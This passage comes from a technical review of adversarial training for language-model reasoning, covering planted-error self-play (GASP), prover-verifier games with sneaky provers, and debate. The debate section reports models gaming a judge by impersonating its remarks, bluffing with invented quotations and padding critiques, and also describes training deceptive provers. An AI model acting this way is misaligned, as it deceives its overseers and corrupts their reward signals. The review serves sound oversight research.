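The solver receives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The polluter is rewarded when the solver gets the answer wrong. Training alternates between the roles, with five updates for each.

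Suppose a problem asks how many six-page booklets can be made from the output of a printer that runs for 12 minutes at 35 pages a minute and spoils 48 pages. The solver's original solution calculates 35 × 12 = 420, then 420 − 48 = 372, then 372 ÷ 6 = 62. The program cuts this solution after the first step, and the polluter changes the second step to 420 − 48 = 378. If the solver continues from the error, it gets 378 ÷ 6 = 63, a plausible whole number. The solver then receives no reward, and the polluter is rewarded. If the solver goes back, redoes the subtraction and answers 62, it receives a reward of 1.

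The method uses only problems that the model can already solve, so a failure is probably due to the planted error rather than the problem's difficulty. This also gets some use out of problems that would otherwise teach the model very little because nearly every attempt succeeds. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) makes such problems hard again by starting the solver from the opening of one of its rare wrong solutions.

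### When no attempt recovers

GRPO also learns nothing from an episode in which all 64 attempts fail. With a probability p of recovering on each attempt, the chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^G

For G = 64, this is about 47% if the solver recovers once in a hundred attempts, but only 6% if it recovers once in a thousand.

For training, a group with one successful attempt is not much better than a group with none. With k successes in the group, GRPO pushes the model towards the average successful attempt and away from the average failed one. When k is 1, the average success is a single attempt, which may have reached the right answer by luck. GASP shows that the noise from this source shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

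This explains why recovery could be slow to learn, but the published figures suggest that complete failure was not typical. Before training, the four models recovered in 12 to 15% of test episodes. If every episode had offered a 12% chance of recovery, nearly every group of 64 would have contained a success. The stalled groups must have come from corruptions much harder than average, or from the training problems, which are harder than the GSM8K test problems. Even without extra help, training raised recovery to between 34 and 44%.

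### Imitating repairs

The "guided" part of GASP gives the solver examples of recovery to copy. GASP shows the model the correct and corrupted versions of the passage and asks for one to four sentences that would follow the corrupted version and correct it. In the printer example, the repair might be "Checking that subtraction, 420 minus 48 is 372, so 372 good pages remain." The repair must not mention the two versions, solve the problem again from the start or, in most cases, give the final answer.

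Training then makes the solver more likely to write this repair after the corrupted passage when it cannot see the correct passage. The imitation term has a small weight of 0.07 for three of the models and 0.04 for the largest, and the developers reduce it to zero towards the end of training. The model writes its own repairs, but it can see the correct passage while doing so. This passage takes no extra work to obtain, because it is what the solver wrote before the polluter changed it.

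*Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses imitation alone. It fine-tunes a model on the model's own new continuations of faulty solutions. It calculates the training loss only on the continuation, so that the model does not learn to repeat the earlier mistake.

Why not have a stronger model write the repairs? GASP's developers argue that a model learns more from text it might have written itself. They estimate the immediate improvement from imitating a repair w as

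gain ≈ η ω π(w) Q ‖∇ log π(w)‖²

Here π(w) is the probability the solver already assigns to the repair w, Q is the solver's chance of reaching the right answer after writing the repair, and η and ω set the size of the update. The last factor measures how strongly the model's parameters affect the probability of w. All else equal, a repair that is ten times as probable brings ten times the gain.

The formula leaves out how learning one repair affects others, which seems a serious omission. A few sentences in another model's style could easily be millions of times less probable than the solver's own wording, and by the formula they should then teach it practically nothing. Yet when GPT-5 wrote the repairs, the smallest model's recovery was 52.7%, compared with 34.4% without repairs. The solver evidently learned something from GPT-5 that it could put in its own words. The developers also argue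 that a penalty for moving away from the starting model would suppress unfamiliar repairs, but their standard settings include no such penalty.

The experiments support the developers' conclusion better than the formula does. All four models learned faster and recovered far more often after training on their own repairs than on GPT-5's, with the same prompt used to write both. The developers also compared the models' internal states before and after training, on questions unrelated to the task. Training on GPT-5's repairs changed these states more and lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, while training on the models' own repairs largely preserved that accuracy.

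A small maze experiment illustrates the forgetting. A program trained to reach a goal from one starting point had to learn to reach it from a misleading corridor. When rewarded only for reaching the goal, it wandered for a long time and lost much of its original skill. When it also imitated its own successful returns to the familiar route, it learned quickly and kept that skill. The experiment had no outside teacher, so it supports imitation in general but not the preference for the model's own repairs.

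### Results on four models

The developers tested two 1.5-billion-parameter models, R1-Distill-Qwen and DeepScaleR, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The table shows percentages. "Unguided" means the same game without repairs for the model to imitate.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Recovery | Error diagnosis | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 58.7 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 0.2 |
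| | Unguided | 60.2 | 34.4 | 15.8 | 2.1 |
| | GPT-5's repairs | 65.8 | 52.7 | 24.1 | 2.8 |
| | GASP | 70.3 | 95.6 | 87.4 | 6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | None | 67.9 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| | Unguided | 69.2 | 36.7 | 18.3 | 1.9 |
| | GPT-5's repairs | 70.8 | 56.0 | 27.8 | 2.6 |
| | GASP | 72.4 | 98.6 | 90.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 77.2 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 2.3 |
| | Unguided | 79.2 | 40.5 | 22.7 | 4.6 |
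| | GPT-5's repairs | 81.4 | 61.4 | 34.9 | 6.3 |
| | GASP | 82.9 | 98.2 | 92.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 84.9 | 14.7 | 18.2 | 4.2 |
| | Unguided | 87.3 | 44.4 | 26.9 | 6.4 |
| | GPT-5's repairs | 89.9 | 66.9 | 40.7 | 8.8 |
| | GASP | 93.7 | 98.7 | 95.1 | 10.7 |

Clean accuracy is the solver's ordinary accuracy on GSM8K. Recovery is its accuracy on GSM8K after GPT-5 has corrupted a passage of a correct solution. The solver did not train on these problems or with GPT-5 as the polluter, but the solutions are cut and corrupted in the same way as in training.

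The error-diagnosis test is less like the training. The model must grade someone else's solution, find the first wrong step and explain the error. GASP never trains this task directly, yet scores rose from below 20% to around 90%. On a set of programming problems, the largest model's score rose from 13.5% to 91.6%. These figures, like those for recovery, cover only problems that the model solved four times out of four. The gains were smaller but still large on the full mathematics test, where the smallest model's score rose from 4.5% to 43.7% and the largest model's from 16.2% to 72.7%.

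GASP also helped when the question was altered rather than the reasoning. On reworded and otherwise altered versions of CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Qwen3-4B improved from 19.8% to 94.7%. CommonsenseQA contains no mathematics, so the benefit extended beyond that subject.

On altered GSM8K questions, the untrained DeepScaleR scored 39.2% over the full set but only 25.6% on the questions whose original versions it reliably solved. This is hard to explain, because the second group should be easier. Either the alterations affected those questions unusually or the results contain a mistake, and both possibilities are reasons for some caution about the large improvements on this test.

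GASP's weakest result is on self-revision, where the developers show the model one of its own wrong solutions, tell it the solution is incorrect and ask for a new one. After GASP, the models corrected between 6.1% and 10.7% of these solutions. If the largest model was tested on all of GSM8K, it corrected about nine of its 83 mistakes. The same model recovered from 98.7% of planted errors. A planted error interrupts a solution the model could otherwise finish, while its own mistakes tend to occur on problems it can't solve. Practice on planted errors seems to help only a little with the model's own mistakes.

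Clean accuracy rose by 4.5 to 11.6 points, but the planted errors may not account for much of that gain. None of the comparison models received the same amount of reinforcement learning on uncorrupted problems, so ordinary training might have produced some of it.

### Trained and fixed corruptions

The developers tested whether the polluter needs to improve during training by running one version with an untrained polluter and another with GPT-5 as the polluter. These figures show recovery on the full GSM8K test.

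| Model | Before training (%) | Untrained polluter (%) | GPT-5 as polluter (%) | Trained polluter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.8 | 30.8 | 74.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 10.2 | 23.1 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.9 | 33.2 | 78.0 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2 | 40.2 | 83.0 | 85.7 |

Training the polluter more than doubled the final recovery rate. But using GPT-5 as the polluter worked nearly as well, even though GPT-5 did not adapt to the solver either. The quality of the corruptions therefore seems to matter much more than adapting them to the solver's changing weaknesses, which added at most five points. That gain is still notable because GPT-5 also wrote the test corruptions, yet models that had practised against GPT-5 did slightly worse on them than models that had practised against a copy of themselves.

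(The two smallest models scored higher here than on clean GSM8K, where they got 70.3% and 72.4%. The likely reason is that each test solution was correct up to the cut, so the solver had some of the work done for it.)

Related methods also gain modestly from adapting the errors during training. *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) started its solver from the openings of a weaker model's wrong solutions, and lengthened or shortened each opening to keep the solver's success rate near 75%. Over five benchmarks, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15.6 points, compared with 13.5 when every opening was a fifth of the wrong solution. Errors from the weaker model were more useful than errors saved from the solver's own past, which did more damage at first but soon lost their effect. Kim and colleagues collected new wrong solutions halfway through training and gained another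 half a point. Both groups measured ordinary accuracy, so their gains cannot be compared with GASP's gains in recovery.

The approach also works beyond written mathematics. DenoiseRL trained a model on simulated household tasks, starting it after a weaker model's bad moves. The model completed 88.1% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 79.9% under ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The recoverability test

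GASP's measure of recovery follows a test in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025), which also interrupted a model's reasoning on a problem it could solve, at points from 0 to 80% of the way through. GASP edits the next passage, whereas Li and Goyal inserted the opening of the same model's reasoning about a different question, so a model that simply continued would answer the wrong question. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) had already used a similar procedure, with an unhelpful thought at the start of the reasoning.

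Li and Goyal tested 15 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. On mathematics problems that all of them could solve every time, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average, and skill at mathematics did not predict recovery well. AM-Thinking-32B scored highest under ordinary conditions but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the small Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. Interruptions at the very beginning did the most harm. Keeping the model's first paragraph, where it usually restates the question, helped most models considerably.

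Three of GASP's four models were among the 15, and they did far better here before any special training:

| Model | Li and Goyal, problems all models solve (%) | Li and Goyal, problems chosen for each model (%) | GASP's test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.6 | 38.6 | 12.4 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 82.4 | 52.9 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.9 | 68.8 | 14.7 |

Part of the difference must come from the test, since reasoning about the wrong question is easier to notice than one altered number. But other studies also found models more resilient than GASP did. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested seven kinds of interference, some adversarial, and found that open reasoning models usually recovered, often after expressing doubt. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, starting R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from the first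 30% of a wrong solution lowered its accuracy by only 12 points.

The length of the replies may also matter. GASP's training limited each continuation to 1,024 tokens, while Li and Goyal allowed 32,000 in their tests. These models normally reason at length, and questioning and redoing a step uses more tokens. If GASP's tests had a limit similar to the one in training, some of the initial failures may have been replies that ran out of tokens, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to make shorter repairs.

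### No practice with valid input

The polluter always plants an error, and nothing in the game inserts a correct passage or fixes a mistake the solver made. A solver could earn full reward by always rejecting the most recent passage and redoing that step, and training would never penalise it for rejecting something useful. This is the same imbalance as in resist-only training, which made models refuse valid corrections.

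Guided Adversarial Self-Play does not measure whether this happened. The test of clean accuracy includes no outside input. The recovery test contains only corrupted passages, and the self-revision test contains only wrong solutions that are labelled as wrong. The diagnosis test comes closest, because its prompt lets the model declare a solution correct. But the reported score covers only whether the model finds and explains errors, so a solver that also found fault with sound solutions could still score well. None of the tests includes a critic's comment, right or wrong.

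Kim and colleagues did look for this side effect, using one of the same models and the same source of training problems. Their solver, like GASP's, practised only on faulty reasoning. They then gave it the first 30% of either a wrong or a right solution to 131 test problems:

| Training | No opening (%) | Wrong opening (%) | Right opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Wrong openings only | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |

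The trained solver lost less from a bad opening but also gained less from a good one. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off. On these figures, the training improves results overall only if more than about 36% of the openings come from wrong solutions. A solver that receives mostly sound work from a colleague would do better without it.

Li and Goyal's second test, *guidability*, measures whether a model can build on correct reasoning from a stronger model. GASP has no such helpful counterpart. They took problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and gave it the opening of a stronger model's correct reasoning. With this help, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time on a shared set of mathematics problems. On problems chosen separately for each model, the average was 26.7%. However, 18.6% of those openings already contained the correct answer, and the models often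 rejected it and went on to a wrong one. Small reasoning models therefore already make poor use of good advice, and training that rewards only suspicion of the reasoning they are given could make this worse.

However, when Li and Goyal trained two small models on mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning and no planted errors, recoverability rose by 15 to 29 points and guidability by about 8.

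## Training the evaluator against a deceiver: prover-verifier games and debate

The methods described so far train a model to defend or repair its own solution. A separate line of research trains a model to decide whether to accept a solution that another model wrote, and to recognise when that solution is deceptive. The possible deceiver is therefore the solution's author rather than its critic. The usual aim is to have a weak but trusted model supervise a stronger one by checking its work, so that people can use the stronger model without having to trust it.

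Researchers call the author the *prover* and the evaluator the *verifier*. Both terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science about how a checker with limited computing power can test the claims of a powerful party it doesn't trust.

### Why the verifier should commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a game between two neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct. They therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no, much as the solver does with the two critics in the Critic-Discernment Game. The researchers wanted a verifier that was *complete*, meaning some prover could convince it of every true claim,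 and *sound*, meaning no prover could convince it of a false one.

Whether the game leads to such a verifier depends on which player commits to a strategy first. A small game in the paper's appendix shows why. A claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the verifier sees only the prover's message, which can be a proof (available only if the claim is true), an admission that the claim is false, or something meaningless. The prover's strategy is either to be honest, sending the proof or the admission as appropriate, or to send the meaningless message every time.

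The prover's penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the verifier assigns to "yes". Some penalties in the paper are infinite, so here we cap the verifier's confidence in any answer at 99%.

If the prover commits to honesty first, the verifier learns to answer yes to proofs and no to admissions. The prover's loss is then almost zero on true claims but 6.64 on false ones, an average of 3.33. If the prover commits to the meaningless message instead, the verifier can do no better than a 50% guess, and the prover's loss is only 1, so it does better by revealing nothing.

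Suppose the verifier commits first to answering yes only when it receives a proof. The prover's loss from being honest is still 3.33, but its loss from sending the meaningless message is 6.64, because the verifier treats that message as a no.

| Who commits first | Prover's penalty for honesty | Prover's penalty for meaningless messages | Prover's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | 3.33 | 1.00 | Meaningless messages |
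| Verifier | 3.33 | 6.64 | Honesty |

Anil and colleagues call the bad outcome "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that nobody can tell what is true. This outcome depends on the logarithmic penalty, which is very large when the verifier confidently answers no. If the prover were scored only on the number of yes answers, it would get a yes half the time with either strategy when it moved first, and would have no reason to prefer one.

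The researchers proved that every equilibrium of the verifier-first game gives a complete and sound verifier, provided that the verifier commits to a strategy before it sees the claim. Otherwise it could choose to always say yes or always say no, whichever suits that claim. If both players commit at the same time, a complete and sound verifier is still a stable outcome, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

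In the experiments, the researchers updated the two networks in turn. They then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. A verifier that had only learned to recognise patterns in its prover's output would fail this test once those patterns changed.

One task used 10 × 10 images containing a small plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover suggested where. In the best of four runs, the verifier accepted all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, even when the researchers optimised the misleading messages directly. Another verifier, trained only with a prover that always cooperated, also accepted all the true claims but rejected none of the false ones, so it was easy to mislead, as with accept-only training. (The paper reports this second result as zero precision, which is impossible for a verifier that accepts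 true claims. The caption of its results table calls the figure specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which fits the result.)

These were toy problems, and the theory describes equilibria that training may never reach. Guan and Hou (2026) studied a related game between a prover and an estimator in *When Debate Fails*. Their agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold against every possible prover from low average error over a set of tasks. The language-model experiments below measure average error or resistance to a few particular attacks, so they offer no guarantee against every possible prover.

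### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models. At OpenAI, they trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They were concerned with *legibility*, or how easily a reader can check a solution. When they trained a model only to get right answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution did worse as this training went on.

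In their version of the game, one prover model plays two roles. The helpful prover should write solutions that are right and convincing, and the sneaky prover should write solutions that are wrong and convincing. The verifier is a smaller model that gives each solution a score, V. It trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, with the loss

−log σ(V_right − V_wrong) + λV²

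The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the right solution scores two points higher than the wrong one, the first term is about 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the term is about 2.13. The second term applies to each solution's score and keeps the scores centred near zero. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the description makes the intention clear.)

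Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. In the first round these come from the starting prover, and later rounds add solutions from the provers trained so far.
2. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier, using reinforcement learning.
3. They reset both models to their starting points and begin the next round. Only the collected solutions carry over.

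Within each round, the verifier is fixed first and the prover then responds to it, which is the order that Anil and colleagues' analysis supports. In theory, a solution that fits the prover's role should always earn more than one that does not, but the reward that worked best does not guarantee this. It compares each solution's score with the average for that problem. If the score is above average, a helpful prover gains the difference for a right solution and loses it for a wrong one. Every other solution earns −1. A right solution that scores slightly below average therefore earns −1, while a wrong one that scores 0.2 above average earns −0.2.

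A second reward that put correctness first worked less well. The sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong, but took longer to become convincing. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which the verifier could tell apart without checking the mathematics. Wang and colleagues gave both of their critics the same prompt to try to avoid this problem.

To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers, using three rewards. These provers generally needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions when the verifier came from a later round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

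A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too weak, and training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover also failed to become more robust. The researchers could not rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If they are right, any method in which the learner and the deceiver are copies of one model has this problem.

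Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's, and many more of them were right. Training also made the verifier more robust. However, the sneaky prover's mistakes seemed to become harder for people in a hurry to spot, although that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

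The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only for right answers, a loss researchers call the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and having a second model make the solution readable. Kim and Lee built a game around this idea and released it in February 2026. They first train a solver purely for accuracy, then freeze it. A *faithful translator* rewrites each of its solutions as a clear argument for the same answer. A *sneaky translator* receives the solver's solution and the correct answer, and writes a convincing argument for a wrong answer. The verifier learns to tell arguments for right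 answers from arguments for wrong ones.

When the solver is wrong, both translators' outputs support something false, so Kim and Lee's reward penalises the faithful translator for highly convincing versions of wrong answers.

They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

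| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for accuracy | 57.0 |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9 |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3 |

The legibility tax disappears almost by construction, because the translator has to keep the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time, and so can rarely lower accuracy. The ordinary game's score of 22.3% probably exaggerates how much accuracy that method loses. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, and that this may have hurt it as much as the pressure to be legible did.

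There is much less evidence that the translations are easy to check. The sneaky translator needed more training to mislead the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's arguments became shorter and better organised. But nobody tested whether people could judge them more accurately.

### Looking for planted errors

A verifier's single score for a whole solution does not show where the mistake is. The Self-Play Critic in *SPC* judges one step at a time and explains its verdict. Its opponent, the sneaky generator, takes a correct step from a solution, chooses one of five kinds of error and rewrites the step to include it.

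Another model first tests the rewritten step by finishing the solution several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The rewrite counts only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one. This excludes harmless edits. It also excludes errors from which the model sometimes recovers, and Guided Adversarial Self-Play tries to teach that kind of recovery.

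If the critic detects the generator's error, it earns +1 and the generator earns −1. If it misses the error, the rewards reverse. The critic also has to judge correct steps, so it can't succeed by objecting to everything.

Fine-tuning on examples raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 62.8% to 70.8%. The game then added 6.9 points, slightly less than the fine-tuning had. The game needs no human labels for individual steps, but the fine-tuning used a large set of them, along with critiques that GPT-4 had edited.

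Two other benchmarks show separately how often the critic recognised sound steps and faulty ones:

| Stage | PRM800K, sound steps (%) | PRM800K, faulty steps (%) | DeltaBench, sound steps (%) | DeltaBench, faulty steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 67.8 | 74.2 | 45.9 | 64.0 |
| After round 1 | 59.4 | 86.1 | 68.4 | 49.3 |
| After round 2 | 74.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 | 52.8 |

The average of the two rates rose on both benchmarks, but the first round made the critic more likely to judge steps faulty on PRM800K and more likely to accept them on DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning. After both rounds, the critic recognised more sound steps and more faulty ones on PRM800K. On DeltaBench, it caught fewer errors than before the game, and its average rose only because it accepted more sound steps.

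The generator and critic also had to be fairly evenly matched. After the first round, the new generator beat the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those matches lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Training instead on matches against the original critic, which the new generator beat 32.5% of the time, raised the score to 77.7%.

The researchers then used the critic to guide other models. Whenever it rejected a step, the solver had to write a new one, up to five times. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 47.0% to 54.5%. Taking the most common of five unguided answers did slightly better, at 55.6%, but combining the two methods reached 62.8%, so the critic contributes something that voting does not. However, the solver must replace a step whenever the critic rejects it, even if the step was right.

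### Debate before a fixed judge

Researchers at OpenAI proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to supervise advanced AI. It trains the models that argue, not the judge who evaluates their arguments. The hope is that a judge who could not find a mistake alone can recognise one when an opponent points it out.

Early results from debate were mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) first showed that training models to debate could improve a judge's accuracy. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one adviser. Debate did better only when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability.

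In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a much larger training experiment. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, wanted to solve a problem with using one model's verdicts to train another. The model in training discovers what impresses the judge and drifts away from what is correct. Their debate has three participants:

- Alice, the solver, writes a solution to a hard mathematics problem.
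- Bob, the critic, reads the solution and comments on it, usually within 50, 100 or 150 words.
- The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right.

Alice and Bob are one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts, and both roles contribute to its training. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not trained. It votes eight times on each solution. If a share r of the votes favours Alice, she earns r and Bob earns 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Neither reward uses the correct answer. The researchers' only reason for choosing problems with known answers was to measure the effects of training.

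They compared debate with training Alice alone on the judge's verdicts, and with rewards based on the correct answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on held-out problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6 |
| Judge, with Bob | 74.7 |
| Known correct answers | 77.3 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and third methods, a gain of only two percentage points. The paper's estimate of a 99.9% chance that debate is better is too confident, because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising after accuracy peaked and began to fall. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth as before. In real use there would be no answer key to show when to stop training, so avoiding the decline matters more than the extra two points.

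Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert remarks that appeared to come from the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Debate prevented the impersonation, although Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. The standard prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but training always rewarded rejection. Bob often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did by the end. A prompt asking for the strongest evidence against Alice led to the same behaviour. Some of Bob's objections identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing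 at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead the critic to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

Bob also stopped improving early. The researchers tested this by matching each version of Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of Alice. Bob made clear progress only during about the first quarter of training, while Alice improved for about the first 40%.

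An experiment in the appendix tested whether Bob could have learned more. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob using the correct answers and two rewards. One rewarded Bob for correctly classifying Alice's solution as right or wrong, and Bob learned to do this reasonably well. The other rewarded Bob when the *judge* reached the correct verdict, and progress was slow. The two rewards are not directly comparable, and the researchers don't know whether the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict. Still, being able to recognise a mistake was evidently not enough to convince the judge. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that solvers failed to use accurate explanations of their errors.

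The judge's ability mattered a great deal. When the researchers weakened it by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, Bob relied mostly on bluffing, with invented quotations and false claims that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply to Bob made the judge focus more on the mathematics and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge, though Alice's replies became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations.

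When the researchers told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, Bob kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary Bob. A solver can therefore learn from a reward that a dishonest critic has partly corrupted, at least when solving the problem correctly is still the easiest way to win.

Bob, the critic, had to train alongside Alice. In preliminary runs, a fixed critic gave no better results than no critic. In Guided Adversarial Self-Play, however, a fixed GPT-5 opponent worked nearly as well as one that adapted. One likely reason for the difference is that Guided Adversarial Self-Play checks answers against the truth, while in debate Alice can increase its reward by exploiting the judge. The critic in debate therefore has to adapt as Alice finds new ways to do this.

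### From judging a solution to answering a critique

Of these experiments, Alice's reply to Bob comes closest to a solver facing criticism of its own answer. But Alice is prompted to argue against the critique as hard as possible, and the judge still rules on the original answer. Alice cannot revise it and has nothing to gain by conceding. Alice therefore practices only resisting criticism, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' results suggest that a solver trained that way might refuse valid corrections.

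The judge weighs a solution against a critique of it, but it isn't trained to do this better. Its failures show how easily confident but misleading arguments can fool a weak model. They don't show how the judge would perform if it were trained on such arguments, as the solver is in the Critic-Discernment Game.

The trained verifiers learn to evaluate other models' solutions, not critiques. A solver could use the same skill to check its first answer after a challenge. This may be harder than checking another model's work, since the blind spots that caused the solver's mistake are likely to affect its check too. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training a model against its own judgments is unsound, because the model's verdict on an answer it is shown does not reliably indicate whether that answer is correct.

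A separate verifier could help a solver without judging the critique at all. Suppose the solver revises its answer as usual, and a verifier then compares the first answer with the second and keeps the one it scores higher. Kirchner and colleagues' loss trains exactly this kind of comparison. If the verifier prefers the right answer to the wrong one with probability q, then a repair survives with probability q and a flip with probability 1 − q. The ratio that decides whether criticism helps becomes

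(r/f) × q/(1 − q)

The solver at the start of this report repairs 40% of its wrong answers and flips 10% of its right ones, a ratio of 4. A verifier that is right 90% of the time would raise that ratio to 36. At 95% initial accuracy, the solver would then finish at about 95.9% instead of 87.5%. The verifier would have to be right about 83% of the time to keep the solver at 95%.

None of these experiments tested a verifier in this role. The calculation also assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the critique, which is optimistic because a misleading critique steers the solver towards a wrong answer that looks right, and the verifier may accept it too.

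## Does the solver learn to judge critiques or only its own answers?

A separate verifier could help a solver by checking its answers, without judging the critique. A solver trained in the Critic-Discernment Game may have learned to check its own answers in the same way. Every critique in the game alleges a mistake, and it comes from the misleading critic if the answer is right and the helpful critic if the answer is wrong. A solver that can tell whether its answer is right can therefore win by keeping right answers and redoing wrong ones, whatever the critique says.

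This would still be a useful skill, but it would fail on problems the solver can't check by itself, which is where a good critic helps most.

### What a critique adds to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much of the work the critique does. Take the odds that the answer is wrong, meaning the probability that it is wrong divided by the probability that it is right. Reading a critique changes them as follows:

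odds after = odds before × P(this critique | answer wrong) / P(this critique | answer right)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. In the game, it is the probability that the helpful critic would write this text divided by the probability that the misleading critic would. Receiving a critique is not evidence in itself, because every answer gets one.

The solver's own check has a likelihood ratio too. If the check and the critique are independent once we know whether the answer is right, we can multiply the two ratios.

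Suppose a solver gets 80% of problems right, so the initial odds of a mistake are 0.25. In the first case, the solver can solve the problem again, and its second attempt disagrees with 90% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. The critique is vague, and the helpful critic is only twice as likely as the misleading one to have written it. In the second case, the problem is too hard to solve again, but the critique claims that a specific step is wrong, and the solver can check that step. It finds the claim true for 80% of helpful critiques and 4% of misleading ones.

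| Case | Odds before | Ratio from own check | Ratio from critique | Odds after | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt disagrees | 0.25 | 18 | 2 | 9 | 90% |
| Second attempt agrees | 0.25 | 0.105 | 2 | 0.053 | 5% |
| No second attempt, allegation holds up | 0.25 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 83% |
| No second attempt, allegation fails | 0.25 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.052 | 5% |

In the first two rows, the solver would make the same decision without the critique, since its own check already puts the chance of a mistake at 82% or 2.6%. In the last two, ignoring the critique would leave the chance at 20% every time. The solver would then keep all its answers and repair nothing. (Strictly, a solver should also consider its chance of finding the right answer, because replacing one wrong answer with another gains nothing.)

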